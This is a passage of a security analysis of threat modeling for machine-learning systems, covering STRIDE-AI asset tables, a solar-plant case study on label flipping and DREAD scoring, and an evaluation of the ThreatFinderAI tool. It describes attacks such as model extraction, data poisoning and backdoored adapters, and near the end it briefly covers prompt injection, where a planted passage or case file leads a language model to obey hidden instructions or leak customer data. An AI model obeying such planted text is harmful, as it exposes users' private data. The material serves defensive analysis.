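Suppose a model has a single weight *w*, and training minimizes *L*(*w*) + λ*R*(*w*), where *L*(*w*) = (*w* − 3)² and *R*(*w*) = *w*². The slope is 2(*w* − 3) + 2λ*w*, which is zero when λ = (3 − *w*)/*w*. If training ended with *w* = 2, then λ was 0.5. A thief who knows *w*, *L* and *R* can calculate λ without opening the file where the team keeps it, so locking that file would not prevent the theft.

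Mauri and Damiani also warn that someone could tamper with hyperparameters to overfit a model to particular training data. They use the word "tampering" in the failure mode, but the row lists neither integrity nor the tampering threat.

The mapping treats learning algorithms as a separate asset and assigns them tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. The danger is greater when a model keeps learning after deployment, because attackers have more chances to distort what it learns. The attacks listed for this asset include adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to mislead a model. They fit badly here because they normally fool a trained model without affecting the algorithm that trained it.

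### Artefacts

The four artefacts appear only in the 2022 tables. Three are descriptions or by-products of a model, and the fourth, the learned index, is a small model.

| Artefact | How it can fail | STRIDE threats | Known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model architecture, the plan of the pipeline | It is too vague to build from, or it reveals interfaces and algorithms | Spoofing, information disclosure | Someone who knows the interfaces gets between two stages and injects harmful data |
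| Hardware design | The running hardware gives away the model's parameters | Information disclosure | Someone measures the hardware in operation and estimates the parameters |
| Data and metadata schemata, which define what each field means | People can't interpret the results, or outsiders learn how to extract training data | Information disclosure | Model inversion, which reconstructs training data from knowledge of the input features |
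| Learned data index, a model that predicts where a record is stored | It reveals how the data is distributed, or it performs badly | Tampering | Index poisoning, which degrades the index too subtly for anyone to notice |

The learned index shows where many of the inconsistencies come from. Its two failures are a leak and poor performance, which would suggest information disclosure and denial of service, but its row lists only tampering. Mauri and Damiani seem to have classified this asset by the attacker's action, poisoning the index, while they classify most of the data assets at least partly by the effect on the model. An append attack on labeled data is tampering by the first standard and denial of service by the second. An analyst should record both because they call for different controls. Access restrictions keep strangers from adding emails, and monitoring the filter's accuracy reveals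 when someone has added them anyway.

### Model outputs

Inferences, the model's outputs, fail when they have high entropy, meaning they convey little useful information. If a spam filter gives an email a 50% chance of being spam, the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two options. At 99%, it is about 0.08 bits. Entropy is a poor test on its own, because a filter that rates every email 99% likely to be harmless is useless even though its outputs have very low entropy.

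Mauri and Damiani assign spoofing, tampering, denial of service and elevation of privilege to inferences. Their example attack is eavesdropping on the results that parts of a distributed model send to each other. They leave out information disclosure, although eavesdropping is the textbook example of it in ordinary STRIDE.

The omission of confidentiality may be deliberate. STRIDE-AI defines confidentiality as revealing nothing beyond the model's input and output, so an eavesdropper who reads a verdict, which is an output, doesn't violate it. He does violate authorization, which the row includes, because only authorized parties may receive outputs. The row agrees with the definitions, but the definitions give an unhelpful result. An analyst who sees "elevation of privilege" will check accounts and permissions, while one who sees "information disclosure" is more likely to ask whether the team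 encrypts its verdicts. Mauri and Damiani's slides also list inference results as something to protect because they may contain intellectual property, which is a clear reason to include confidentiality.

The 2022 tables do not change this row. They add the deployed model, with all six threats, but an analyst assessing a stream of verdicts will look under inferences. Repudiation is also missing there, although STRIDE-AI's version of non-repudiation is specifically about outputs. In the case study, Mauri and Damiani include repudiation for streamed inferences.

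### Feature pipelines and endpoints

The 2021 table has no row for the feature pipeline, the code that turns an email into numbers such as a link count. The closest asset in the 2022 tables is data pre-processing algorithms, whose listed threats are tampering and denial of service. For example, an attacker might make information the code needs unavailable. Mauri and Damiani describe these algorithms as a way to improve training data, but a feature pipeline must also process every email that arrives after deployment, in the same way it processed the training set.

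The rest of this row is an addition to the published STRIDE-AI. The pipeline should compute the same features in training and in use, deliver them on time, and keep the contents of the emails private. It can fail without an attacker. For example, if the training code counts links in the whole email but the live code stops after the first page, the filter will receive lower counts than it was trained on, and its verdicts will get worse.

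If the pipeline also queries an outside service for the sender's reputation, an attacker can impersonate the service (spoofing), edit the stored reputations (tampering), read them to find out who writes to whom (information disclosure) or block the service (denial of service). Elevation of privilege, in its ordinary sense, also belongs in the row because the pipeline has to read emails from strangers, and a flaw in the code could let an email run commands. Foundjem and colleagues found that improper input validation and buffer overflows, which can make this possible, were among the most frequent vulnerabilities in machine learning repositories. Repudiation is not in the row because none of the functions above requires a record of who did what. A team that wants to know who changed a feature's definition should add that function and the repudiation threat.

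The nearest published row for the inference endpoint is the deployed model, which Mauri and Damiani describe as taking inputs from users and returning outputs. They assign it all six threats but don't match its attacks to threats, and an endpoint can have faults even when the model behind it has none. Foundjem and colleagues separate the two, classing models as data assets and the interfaces of machine learning services as software assets, where the dangers include misconfiguration and exposed credentials.

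A row for the endpoint, again an addition to the published tables, looks like this:

| Threat | How the spam filter's endpoint could fail |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | An attacker uses a customer's stolen key, or a fake server answers in the filter's place |
| Tampering | Someone changes an email or a verdict on its way through |
| Repudiation | The company denies that its filter blocked an invoice, and the endpoint kept no log |
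| Information disclosure | The endpoint exposes customers' emails through its logs, or returns more detail than customers need |
| Denial of service | A flood of requests keeps real emails waiting |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone without an account gets verdicts, or an ordinary customer reaches the controls for replacing the model |

Evasion has no obvious place in this table, which is a serious weakness because the attack is so common. Suppose a spammer rewords a message and the filter lets it through. The verdict came from the filter, nobody altered it, and the spammer was entitled to send an email. The filter still works on most messages, so it is available. Mauri and Damiani list evasion beside the deployed model without indicating which of the six properties it violates. Integrity seems the closest, but only if it covers the correctness of a verdict and not just unauthorized changes.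 An analyst who applies the definitions literally could fill in every row above and miss evasion.

### Does model extraction violate confidentiality?

Mauri and Damiani list model extraction, which means copying a model through queries, as a threat to model parameters. The properties of this asset include confidentiality, but it is doubtful that extraction violates confidentiality as they define it.

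Consider a filter that computes a score from the number of links and the number of exclamation marks:

score = −2 + 0.5 × links + 0.2 × exclamation marks.

A positive score means spam. If the endpoint returns the score, a customer can learn the formula from three emails. An email with no links or exclamation marks scores −2. Adding one link raises the score to −1.5, so a link is worth 0.5. Adding one exclamation mark instead raises it to −1.8, so an exclamation mark is worth 0.2. Learning a linear formula with 100 features takes 101 queries.

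Each exchange revealed an input and an output, which the definition permits, and the customer worked out the rest from these. Every informative answer also reveals a little about the weights, so if we read the definition as forbidding that, no useful model would be confidential.

The formal definition does not cover the secrecy of the model's parameters either, because it protects entries in the training set. Even if a team trained the filter with a very strict limit on what it reveals about any one email, three queries would still recover the formula. The function list for model parameters requires that they reveal nothing about the training data or the hyper-parameters, but it does not require the parameters themselves to stay secret.

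Model theft can harm the owner even when the weights stay secret. Suppose the endpoint returns only "spam" or "not spam". Doubling all three numbers in the formula never changes a verdict, so the attacker can't determine which version the company uses, however many queries he sends. He only needs a substitute that gives the same verdicts. Foundjem and colleagues found model-stealing attacks on commercial language models, which they report as missing from ATLAS, a standard catalog of attacks on machine learning.

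So extraction through ordinary queries violates neither authorization nor confidentiality as STRIDE-AI defines it. It still belongs under information disclosure, because the company sells only verdicts and extraction reveals the formula that produces them. Cox (2025), in *Threat Modeling AI Beyond the Hype and Theater to Proactive Security*, lists extraction among attacks on the privacy of training data. That classification doesn't help much, because the customer in the example above learned the whole formula but nothing definite about any training email.

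A team that wants to protect its model needs a more specific property, such as a limit on how closely a copy built from a given number of queries may match the original. Marchal and colleagues conclude that teams must restrict and monitor access to a model. Both measures guard against this kind of copying even when each individual query is allowed.

### Newer assets

Many systems built on large language models have assets that the 2022 tables do not include, but the method extends to them fairly easily. The rows below are also additions.

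| Asset | What it is for | How it could fail | STRIDE threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference log | Records which of two answers people preferred, so that training can favor similar answers | Someone reverses the choices, floods the log with random ones, submits them as a trusted rater, or reads users' conversations | Spoofing, tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |
| Fine-tuning adapter | A small set of extra weights that changes how a large model behaves | A stranger publishes a backdoored adapter under a known developer's name, someone swaps the file, it gives away private training data, or it stops working after an update to the large model | Spoofing, tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |
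| Vector store | A database that finds passages similar in meaning to a question and supplies them to the model | Someone plants a false passage, a search returns another customer's file, junk crowds out useful results, or the model obeys instructions in a planted passage | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service, elevation of privilege |
| System prompt | The developer's standing instructions, which the model receives along with each user's message | Someone edits the instructions, a user gets the model to repeat them, a bad edit makes it refuse everything, or a user's message overrides them | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service, elevation of privilege |

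Preference logs are similar to labeled data and have the same problem with authorized insiders. If a service invites every user to rate its answers, users who vote dishonestly do not violate integrity on a literal reading, because they are authorized to vote. An adapter is a small pre-trained model and carries the same supply chain risk.

The published asset closest to a vector store is the learned data index. The mapping assigns only tampering to that asset, so an analyst who copied its row would miss information disclosure, such as a search that returns another customer's file.

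System prompts also show a flaw in the definition of confidentiality, which allows a model to reveal its input. The system prompt is part of that input, so a user who persuades a chatbot to recite its developer's instructions has not breached confidentiality under the definition. The definition assumes that the person who receives the output also wrote the input. That was true of most spam filters, but a chatbot's developer writes part of its input. Elevation of privilege also needs its ordinary meaning here, since the user is allowed to send messages but not to give orders with the developer's authority.

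### The assets against the six threats

In the table below, ✓ marks a threat that Mauri and Damiani list in their 2022 general tables. A plus sign marks a threat added here, based either on their own failure modes, attacks and definitions or on applying the method to an asset they don't cover. Spoofing is added for augmented and validation data because their tags can come from the same outside firm as the training labels. "Trained weights" combines the published rows for model parameters and trained models, and the feature pipeline row builds on the one for pre-processing algorithms.

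| Asset | Spoofing | Tampering | Repudiation | Information disclosure | Denial of service | Elevation of privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | | | | | ✓ | |
| Raw data | ✓ | + | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Pre-processed data | | ✓ | | + | ✓ | |
| Labeled data | ✓ | ✓ | | + | + | |
| Augmented data | + | ✓ | | + | ✓ | |
| Validation data | + | ✓ | | + | ✓ | |
| Held-out test cases | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | |
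| Feature pipeline | + | ✓ | | + | ✓ | + |
| Hyper-parameters | | + | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Learning algorithms | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Trained weights | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Deployed model | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Inference endpoint | + | + | + | + | + | + |
| Inferences | ✓ | ✓ | + | + | ✓ | ✓ |
| Model architecture | ✓ | | | ✓ | | |
| Hardware design | | | | ✓ | | |
| Data and metadata schemata | | | | ✓ | | |
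| Learned data index | | ✓ | | + | + | |
| Preference log | + | + | | + | + | |
| Fine-tuning adapter | + | + | | + | + | |
| Vector store | | + | | + | + | + |
| System prompt | | + | | + | + | + |

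## What did the solar power case study show?

The one worked case in the STRIDE-AI papers showed a weakness in a system that predicts equipment failures at solar plants. The plants' data loggers sign their sensor readings, but the operator adds the training labels afterwards, so the signature stays valid even if someone changes a label.

The operator is Light-source, which Mauri and Damiani describe as one of the major European renewable energy providers. It was a partner in TOREADOR, the EU research project whose platform runs the model, and in THREAT-ARREST, an EU security project that helped fund the STRIDE-AI work. Mauri and Damiani did the analysis themselves. They don't mention an independent analyst, a comparison with another method or a later check against real incidents. The case therefore shows how the method works on a real system, but not how many threats it misses.

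### From a solar plant to a prediction

Light-source wants to predict hardware failures before they cause power cuts, and to manage the flow of power with less waste. The data takes eight steps:

1. Sensors at a power station send readings to a data logger, a card with a network connection and a root of trust (the protected component that its security depends on).
2. The logger forwards the readings to a receiver on Light-source's own platform.
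3. A program called the anonymity agent pre-processes them and removes metadata. It leaves the metadata in training data alone, because those are dummy values.
4. The processed data goes to a connector on the TOREADOR platform.
5. TOREADOR stores the data and feeds it to the model, either for training and validation or for prediction.
6. In production, TOREADOR returns the predictions to Light-source.
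7. Light-source's employees log in to a dashboard and examine them.
8. The company acts on the predictions, for example by servicing a component before it fails.

The readings include power, voltage, current, frequency and alarms. The metadata are more revealing because, according to Mauri and Damiani, they include each plant's GPS coordinates and details of the organization or individual that owns it.

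The eight-step description does not include signing or labeling. Mauri and Damiani say only in their discussion of the threats that the loggers sign the data and that Light-source's platform adds the labels before sending the training set to TOREADOR. An analyst who had only the eight steps would lack both facts, and the main finding depends on them.

### Following the training data

The 2021 paper follows one asset all the way through, the stream of training data from Light-source to TOREADOR. This stream counts as labeled data, for which the general table lists the threats of spoofing and tampering.

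A security expert and the system's developers then draw a threat tree for each. For spoofing, an attacker could pose as Light-source and send TOREADOR false training data, or pose to Light-source as the TOREADOR model. Mauri and Damiani's teaching slides list conditions that would allow this, such as an unauthenticated connection between the platforms or stolen credentials for either. The slides label this tree "tampering", but it fits the paper's account of spoofing much better.

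The tampering tree is more specific to machine learning. In one branch, injection, the attacker adds data that did not come from Light-source, with random or chosen labels. In the other, the attacker flips labels in Light-source's own data. Either is enough to tamper with the data, so a control that stops only one leaves the other open. The slides call adding a control "tree pruning" because the analyst can cut off any branch that the control makes impossible.

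Mauri and Damiani cut off the injection branch because the loggers sign the data. They keep label flipping.

### Why a signature misses a flipped label

A logger signs a reading *x* with a secret key to produce a signature *s*. Anyone with the matching public key can check that *s* belongs to *x*. Later, Light-source's platform adds a label *y*, such as whether the equipment failed within a week. The training record is now (*x*, *s*, *y*), but the check still involves only *x* and *s*. If an attacker changes *y* from "failed" to "did not fail", the signature remains valid.

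Flipping a few labels could do a lot of damage because failures are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 training readings came shortly before a failure. An attacker who flips those 20 labels changes only 2% of the training labels, but leaves the model with no correctly labeled failures to learn from. If the model learns to predict "no failure" every time, it will be right about 98% of the time on similar readings and miss every breakdown.

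The injection branch is harder to dismiss than it appears in the tree. A signature shows that a reading came from a logger, but the reading may still be false if someone has interfered with the sensor. Unless the system checks for duplicates, an attacker could also resend old readings with their valid signatures under new labels. The signatures help only if someone verifies them, and Mauri and Damiani do not say where that happens. If Light-source verifies them before the anonymity agent processes the data, an attacker could still inject records afterwards. If TOREADOR verifies them, any change the agent has made to a reading could invalidate its signature.

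They are more cautious when rating the threats. They write that adding new data takes more effort than flipping existing labels, which implies that injection is difficult but possible. This seems closer to the truth than deleting the branch.

The tree, which they call simplified, also omits deletion, although their failure modes for labeled data include missing items. Removing the 20 failure records would have much the same effect as flipping their labels, and every remaining signature would still be valid.

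One remedy for flipped labels is to sign each reading again together with its label. This would expose changes made between labeling and training, but not a label that was false when entered. Mauri and Damiani leave the choice of controls outside the scope of their paper, but they suggest a general framework of distributed ledgers, which are shared records that are hard to alter unnoticed. A ledger would have the same limit, since it would also preserve any false labels entered into it.

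### How much of this came from STRIDE-AI?

The lookup table supplied only the threat category, "tampering". To connect it to the labels, the expert needed to know about label flipping and when Light-source adds its labels. A competent analyst with a detailed data-flow diagram might have found the same gap by checking each store and flow for tampering. The case study did not compare the two approaches, so it cannot show whether starting from assets made the discovery more likely.

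*Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* applies STRIDE to a data-flow diagram of a healthcare system. It criticizes the 2022 STRIDE-AI paper and two other studies for lacking a proper system model and for not showing how to combine conventional attacks with attacks on machine learning.

The first criticism is a little harsh, since Mauri and Damiani do draw the architecture and mark the assets on it. The second is fair. Their spoofing tree covers stolen credentials and their tampering tree covers flipped labels, but the most likely attack may need both. Someone could trick a Light-source employee into revealing a password, log in to the labeling platform, and change the labels. Mauri and Damiani acknowledge that spoofing may lead to tampering, but they analyze and score the two threats separately.

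### Two points between the risks

Mauri and Damiani score the threats with DREAD. The table below also includes a threat to the trained model from the 2022 paper and a similar threat to the training data from the slides. The slides give a total of 16, which makes an average of 3.2.

| Threat | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
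| Spoofing, training data | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 4.0 |
| Tampering, training data | 7 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 4.4 |
| Tampering, trained model (2022) | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5.2 |
| Substitution of training data (slides) | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3.2 |

For the training data, the spoofing ratings total 20 points and the tampering ratings total 22, so raising any one spoofing rating by two would make the averages equal.

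There is a good case for raising spoofing's damage rating. If spoofing can lead to tampering, an attacker who poses as Light-source may be able to do everything that an attacker who tampers with the data can. Raising the rating from 5 to 7 brings spoofing's score to 4.4.

The exploitability score is also debatable, because a single 4 covers every branch of the spoofing tree. TOREADOR supports two-factor authentication, but Mauri and Damiani note that stealing credentials may be easier if Light-source's users have only a username and password. A team that gave credential theft a 7 for exploitability would get an average of 4.6 and rank spoofing above tampering.

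The choice of ratings also affects the gap between threats. Spoofing scores higher than tampering only on discoverability. If the team left that rating out, spoofing would average 3.25 and tampering 4.25, widening the gap from 0.4 to 1.

The ratings can be unstable even when the same people supply them. In the slides, an attacker gets between the platforms and substitutes training data, which is close to the threat the 2021 paper describes under spoofing. Three of the five ratings match the paper's, but damage and discoverability are each two points lower in the slides. Potential damage is rated 3 out of 10, although the accompanying note describes it as "high" because the attacker could create a permanent backdoor.

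Another problem is that the slides seem to use discoverability in two senses. They define it as how likely an attacker is to know that the vulnerability exists, but the note for this example describes the substitution as hard to discover by testing the model, which sounds more like a problem for the defender. A flaw that attackers find easily but defenders rarely notice would score high in the first sense and low in the second.

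Mauri and Damiani warn that DREAD can give inconsistent results because the ratings are subjective, citing a study of security experts that Damiani co-wrote. They present it as suitable for a quick preliminary assessment but not as a team's only method. According to the slides, Microsoft, which developed DREAD, has abandoned it. Both training data threats count as "medium risk" in the paper, and a team would do better to rely on that category than on the 0.4 difference in their scores. It could reasonably deal with weak passwords first, since a stolen password may also give an attacker access to the labels.

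### The missing threat

The appendix to the 2021 paper covers nine assets. With six possible threats for each, there are 54 possible asset-threat pairs, and Mauri and Damiani select 26 of them.

| Asset | Spoofing | Tampering | Repudiation | Information disclosure | Denial of service | Elevation of privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess raw data | ✓ | ✓ | | | | |
| Raw data, streamed | ✓ | ✓ | | | | |
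| Raw data, in batches | ✓ | ✓ | | | | ✓ |
| Training data, streamed | ✓ | ✓ | | | | |
| Training and validation data, streamed | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ |
| Input data, streamed | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| Model parameters and hyper-parameters | | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| Inferences, streamed | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| Inferences, in batches | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| **Total** | **8** | **9** | **4** | **0** | **2** | **3** |

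Tampering applies to every asset and information disclosure to none. In the 2022 appendix, the eight data assets have the same threats as before, which make up 24 of the 48 possible asset-threat pairs, and information disclosure is still missing.

The general table lists information disclosure for raw data, and three of the nine assets are raw data, so the table doesn't explain the gap. The method lets the expert choose which properties matter for each asset, and the expert must have decided that confidentiality didn't matter here, though Mauri and Damiani give no reason.

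The anonymity agent is the most likely one. It removes the metadata before production data leaves Light-source, and the training data has only dummy metadata. But the agent acts at the third step, so it doesn't protect data that someone steals from a logger or the receiver. It also doesn't hide the predictions, which a saboteur could use to find equipment that is already weak.

The threats the case does include can also lead to leaks. An attacker who poses as the TOREADOR model could receive the training data that Light-source meant to send to TOREADOR. The table lists this as spoofing, so a team that relied on the table might authenticate the platforms properly but leave stored copies of the data unencrypted.

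Mauri and Damiani consider theft in their slides. They describe an attacker who eavesdrops on the sensors' connections, and one who physically reaches the root of trust at a sensor site, steals a key and uses it to obtain inference data. They recommend surveillance of the site. The stolen key would also threaten integrity, because an attacker who could sign false readings with it would make the injection branch viable again.

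If the anonymity agent is the reason for the omission, the table should still list information disclosure and name the agent as a control. Mauri and Damiani do roughly this with injection, showing that they considered it before ruling it out. An empty cell could mean that the expert ruled out a threat or that nobody thought of it. A second analyst working independently might have revealed which it was.

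Denial of service has a similar gap. The table lists it for inferences but not for the input data, although the model can't make predictions if an attacker blocks its inputs. A team could trace the missing predictions back to the blocked inputs, but only if it used the dependencies between assets as well as the table.

### A slow model counted as tampering

The 2022 paper adds a second worked example, the trained model. To illustrate tampering, Mauri and Damiani describe an attacker with remote access to the platform who slows the model down, for example by running it on a CPU instead of a GPU. They estimate that this would double the delay, so the predictions would be out of date when they arrived.

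This is a better example of denial of service, the other threat in the general table's row for trained models. The predictions are correct but late, and the attacker has not changed the weights. STRIDE-AI defines availability as producing useful outputs, and an outdated prediction is less useful. Mauri and Damiani make this connection in the same case study, writing that the software library used for training needs availability to finish training or inference "within the deadline".

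Calling the attack tampering could lead a team to choose the wrong control, although the label is defensible because the attacker has changed how the platform runs the model. Checking the weights file for changes would find nothing, while an alarm for slow responses would catch the problem immediately. The discussion also omits the more obvious way to tamper with a trained model, which is to replace it with a poisoned one, even though the general table lists that attack.

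Mauri and Damiani cite *Sponge Examples* by Shumailov and colleagues for attacks that increase a model's delay. The paper is about inputs designed to make a model use as much time or energy as possible. An attacker who can submit such inputs doesn't need remote access to the platform and doesn't have to change any settings, so there is even less reason to call the attack tampering.

The paper gives the slowdown a DREAD score of 5.2, the highest of its three, without explaining the individual ratings. It is hard to see why the slowdown should outrank flipped labels, which could make the model miss failures for as long as it stays in use. Mauri and Damiani don't say how long a prediction normally takes, and an increase from one second to two would hardly matter to a crew planning next week's repairs. It could matter more for managing the flow of power, where decisions may be more urgent.

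## Can software do the asset mapping, and do its users find the threats?

Software can look up the threats to an asset, but a person still has to identify the system's assets. ThreatFinderAI is a free web tool from the University of Zurich and armasuisse, Switzerland's defense procurement office. Its users draw a system with symbols for AI assets, and the software lists threats to those assets. In a small test, four of seven users ended up with every threat that a group of experts had found. This is weak evidence that users can find threats, because the tool's library already contained all of those threats and anyone could display the whole library by placing six symbols.

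*Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) presents the tool as an answer to two weaknesses of STRIDE-AI: analysts do the mapping by hand, and Mauri and Damiani tried it on a single case without users. The tool borrows STRIDE-AI's extended security properties, but it isn't strictly a STRIDE method because it returns named threats, such as data poisoning, instead of the six STRIDE categories. It began as Sharif's bachelor's thesis, *Design and Implementation of a Threat Modeling Approach for AI-based Systems* (2023), which describes the user test in much more detail than the later paper.

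### The seven steps

1. The user describes the project and picks a key asset and a key security property, such as customer data and confidentiality.
2. The user draws the system in diagrams.net, a widely used diagram editor that is built into the tool. The drawing should cover the whole lifecycle. For a pre-trained model, this includes the data collection, even if a supplier did it.
3. The software reads the symbols in the drawing and compiles a list of assets.
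4. It looks up threats to those assets in ENISA's report, the MITRE ATLAS catalog or the AI Exchange, a guide from the software security foundation OWASP.
5. The user reviews the results and adds the relevant threats to the threat model. The software highlights threats to the key asset or property.
6. The software looks up controls that match each threat's lifecycle stage. Monitoring how people use a model, for example, belongs to the production stage.
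7. The user estimates what the remaining risks could cost, and the software simulates the losses.

A team that only wants a safer design can stop after the sixth step. Users exercise most of their judgment in the second and fifth steps, where they decide what to draw and which threats to keep.

### Seventy-two symbols, six lists

The tool has one symbol for each of 72 assets in ENISA's inventory, sorted into ENISA's six groups.

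| Group | Symbols | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 10 | Raw data, labeled data, validation data |
| Models | 11 | Hyper-parameters, trained models |
| Actors | 8 | Data owner, cloud provider |
| Processes | 13 | Data labeling, model tuning |
| Environment and tools | 16 | Processors, visualization tools |
| Artefacts | 14 | Access control lists, model architecture |

The lookup uses a knowledge graph, a set of entries with links between them. The graph links each symbol to its group, and each threat in the library to the groups it can affect. When the software finds a "labeled data" symbol in a drawing, it looks up the symbol's group, "data", and returns every threat linked to that group. It does the same for validation data.

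So the 72 symbols lead to only six lists of threats. ThreatFinderAI has separate symbols for training and validation data but doesn't account for the differences in function that STRIDE-AI uses to distinguish them. This makes its mapping faster but much coarser than Mauri and Damiani's.

The results can be odd. In the example entry Sharif gives from the ENISA library, data poisoning affects processes, tools and models, but not data. The software would therefore list data poisoning for a drawing that contains only a visualization tool, but not for one that contains only a training set. A realistic drawing contains symbols from several groups, so poisoning will normally appear somewhere on the list, though perhaps beside the wrong asset.

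Sharif's version also lost detail in the security properties. Users could select any of STRIDE-AI's six properties, but the library labeled threats only with confidentiality, integrity and availability, so selecting authenticity, authorization or non-repudiation had no effect on the results. Sharif knew this but offered all six to see which ones people would choose.

### The healthcare test

The test used the design of AISym4MED, a platform for sharing anonymized clinical data and training models on it. Four experts first analyzed it without the tool. Two had a background in conventional security, one in AI security and one in data science. They searched industry reports and academic papers by hand and listed 44 threats, from stolen passwords and cross-site scripting to theft of hyper-parameters and biased synthetic data. A few of the threats appear in several parts of the platform.

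The tool's library held 96 threats, including all 44 from the experts' list. This may be the study's most useful result, since a team could have started from the library and skipped much of the reading. But the experts had also drawn on industry reports, so some overlap was likely.

Seven participants then received the platform's diagram, a written description and a video tutorial. They placed asset symbols over the parts of the diagram they considered critical, chose the properties that needed protection, and exported the resulting list of threats. Von der Assen and colleagues write that none of the seven reported any knowledge of cybersecurity, but Sharif writes that the third participant had professional experience in IT security.

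The table combines the results from the paper and the thesis. The thesis gives the length of the list only for participants who found every threat.

| Participant | Degree | Found all 44 | Length of list | Usability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data science | Yes | 1,668 | 55 |
| 2 | Data science | Yes | 901 | 70 |
| 3 | Software systems | Yes | 296 | 85 |
| 4 | Software systems | No | | 52.5 |
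| 5 | Information systems | No | | 52.5 |
| 6 | Pharmacy | Yes | 1,232 | 75 |
| 7 | Law | No | | 45 |

The paper reports that only four of the seven participants (57%) identified all potential threats, but its summary of the experiment states that "participants effectively identified all potential threats".

The three failures show that the test measured whether participants gave the software complete input. Participant 4 used symbols from all six groups but did not select confidentiality, so the software hid some threats. Participant 5 used symbols from only three groups, and Participant 7 used every group except actors. None of the three looked at any of the 44 threats and wrongly dismissed it.

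A user could have quickly earned a perfect score without reading anything about the healthcare platform. Sharif concedes that the position of a symbol made no difference, and that one symbol from each group, placed anywhere, would bring up the entire library if the user applied no filter. Among the participants who succeeded, Participant 1 placed every symbol in the library on the diagram, and Participant 6 started the same way but later removed some.

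When a library already contains all the answers, a test can show at most whether users select the right ones, not whether they would discover a threat the library lacks, which is what a team with an unusual system needs to know. This test barely measured selection either, because participants chose symbols and filters, not individual threats. It also had no control group doing the same task without the tool, so it can't show whether the tool helped.

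### Forty-four threats in a list of 1,668

The 2024 paper gives no false-positive rate, although it says that users have to discard less relevant threats. Sharif does count the surplus, by subtracting the experts' 44 threats from the length of each successful participant's list. He calls the remainder "noise", and it ranges from 252 entries for participant 3 to 1,624 for participant 1. By that count, between 3% and 15% of a list was useful.

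These figures make the lists look worse than they were. The library has only 96 distinct threats, so a list of 1,668 must repeat many of them. Sharif's subtraction counts every repeat of a relevant threat as noise. Removing the repeats would leave at most 96 entries. If each of the experts' threats matches one of those 96, the experts did not list the other 52, a little over half.

Some of the 52 may be real dangers that the experts missed. Von der Assen and colleagues don't claim that the expert list is complete, and Sharif makes the same point. Still, Sharif concludes that the surplus creates too much work and proposes dividing the six groups into smaller ones. Smaller groups would also help with the coarse mapping.

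### Usability

Participants also filled in the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-statement questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. The seven scores average 62.1, below the usual benchmark of 68, which is roughly the average across many products. The paper calls the result acceptable, but it is a D on Sharif's grading chart.

Sharif argues that the true figure is higher because some participants contradicted themselves and others made little effort. Without participant 7, the lawyer, the average rises to 65, still below the benchmark. The two data scientists with practical AI experience, who are the tool's intended users, gave it 55 and 70. Their average of 62.5 is also below the benchmark.

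Dropping unhappy participants after seeing their answers is bad practice, and it isn't needed to show that a result from seven people is uncertain. A standard 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 49 to 76, so the tool could be clearly worse than most software or somewhat better.

The participants' complaints are more informative than the average. Several didn't know how many symbols they could place on one component, and two lost track of symbols they had stacked. Four wanted to know how the symbols related to the threats. Sharif had withheld this because anyone who knew it could have displayed every threat at once. The tool's intended users would draw their own system from scratch, which should avoid some of this confusion, but nobody in the test did that.

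### The law firm

The paper's second evaluation concerns a legal advisory company that writes many similar objection letters. An adviser reads the case, and an assistant fills in a template with the customer's details. The company wanted to know whether a large language model could write the letters from customer records in its existing cloud database and case files from an outside service.

The company chose confidentiality as the key property and customer data as the key asset. An expert on cloud systems drew the architecture, and the software extracted ten assets from it. The confidentiality filter left four: customer information, case files, the prompt and the model's output. The expert set the case files aside because they came from a third party, and concentrated on customer information, for which the tool listed six threats. Three applied only to model development, and the company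 wasn't going to train a model on its customers' data. That left three:

- Customer data leaks to the model's provider through the prompt.
- The output contains sensitive data, such as copyrighted text or a customer's details.
- Someone steals the data from the customer database.

The company already knew about the third, since its data was in the cloud with or without a language model. For the other two, the tool listed controls including anonymizing the prompt, monitoring the output and having a person review each letter.

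This result supports the tool more than the healthcare test did. The expert started with nothing and found two relevant threats and a few workable controls, and the shortlist was brief enough to discuss. But the filters are partly responsible for what is missing. The company considered integrity less important because an adviser would check every letter. Yet it later priced the risk that nobody would notice copyrighted text in a letter, so it did not fully trust that check.

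The case files also deserved more attention. A malicious file could contain instructions, and a model with access to other customers' records might follow them and copy someone else's details into a letter. This attack involves both integrity and confidentiality, so a user who selects one property and one asset at the outset can easily filter it out.

### From two guesses to a distribution

For the last step, the company estimated how often each kind of loss might occur in ten years and how much each event would cost. Each estimate has a low value, a high value and a confidence level. The software models the cost of an event with a log-normal distribution, which has no negative values and a long tail of expensive events. It models the number of events with a Poisson distribution, the standard choice for counting independent events over a fixed period. It then draws 100,000 values from both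 and reports three points of the resulting distribution: an "optimistic" loss that 20% of outcomes fall below, an "expected" loss that is the median rather than the average, and a "pessimistic" loss that 80% of outcomes fall below.

One can check the published results without running the simulation. Suppose an event costs between *a* and *b* with 90% confidence. If the other 10% is split evenly between the two tails, the log-normal distribution has

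median = √(*ab*), σ = ln(*b*/*a*) / (2 × 1.645), average = median × exp(σ²/2).

For lost customers, the company gave a range of 100,000 to 500,000 Swiss francs per event. This gives a median of about 224,000 francs, a σ of 0.49 and an average of about 252,000 francs. The other averages in the table are calculated the same way, except that the legal dispute uses 1.96 instead of 1.645 because its confidence level is 95%.

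| | Data protection fine | Lost customers | Legal dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in ten years | 0 to 2 | 0 to 5 | 0 to 1 |
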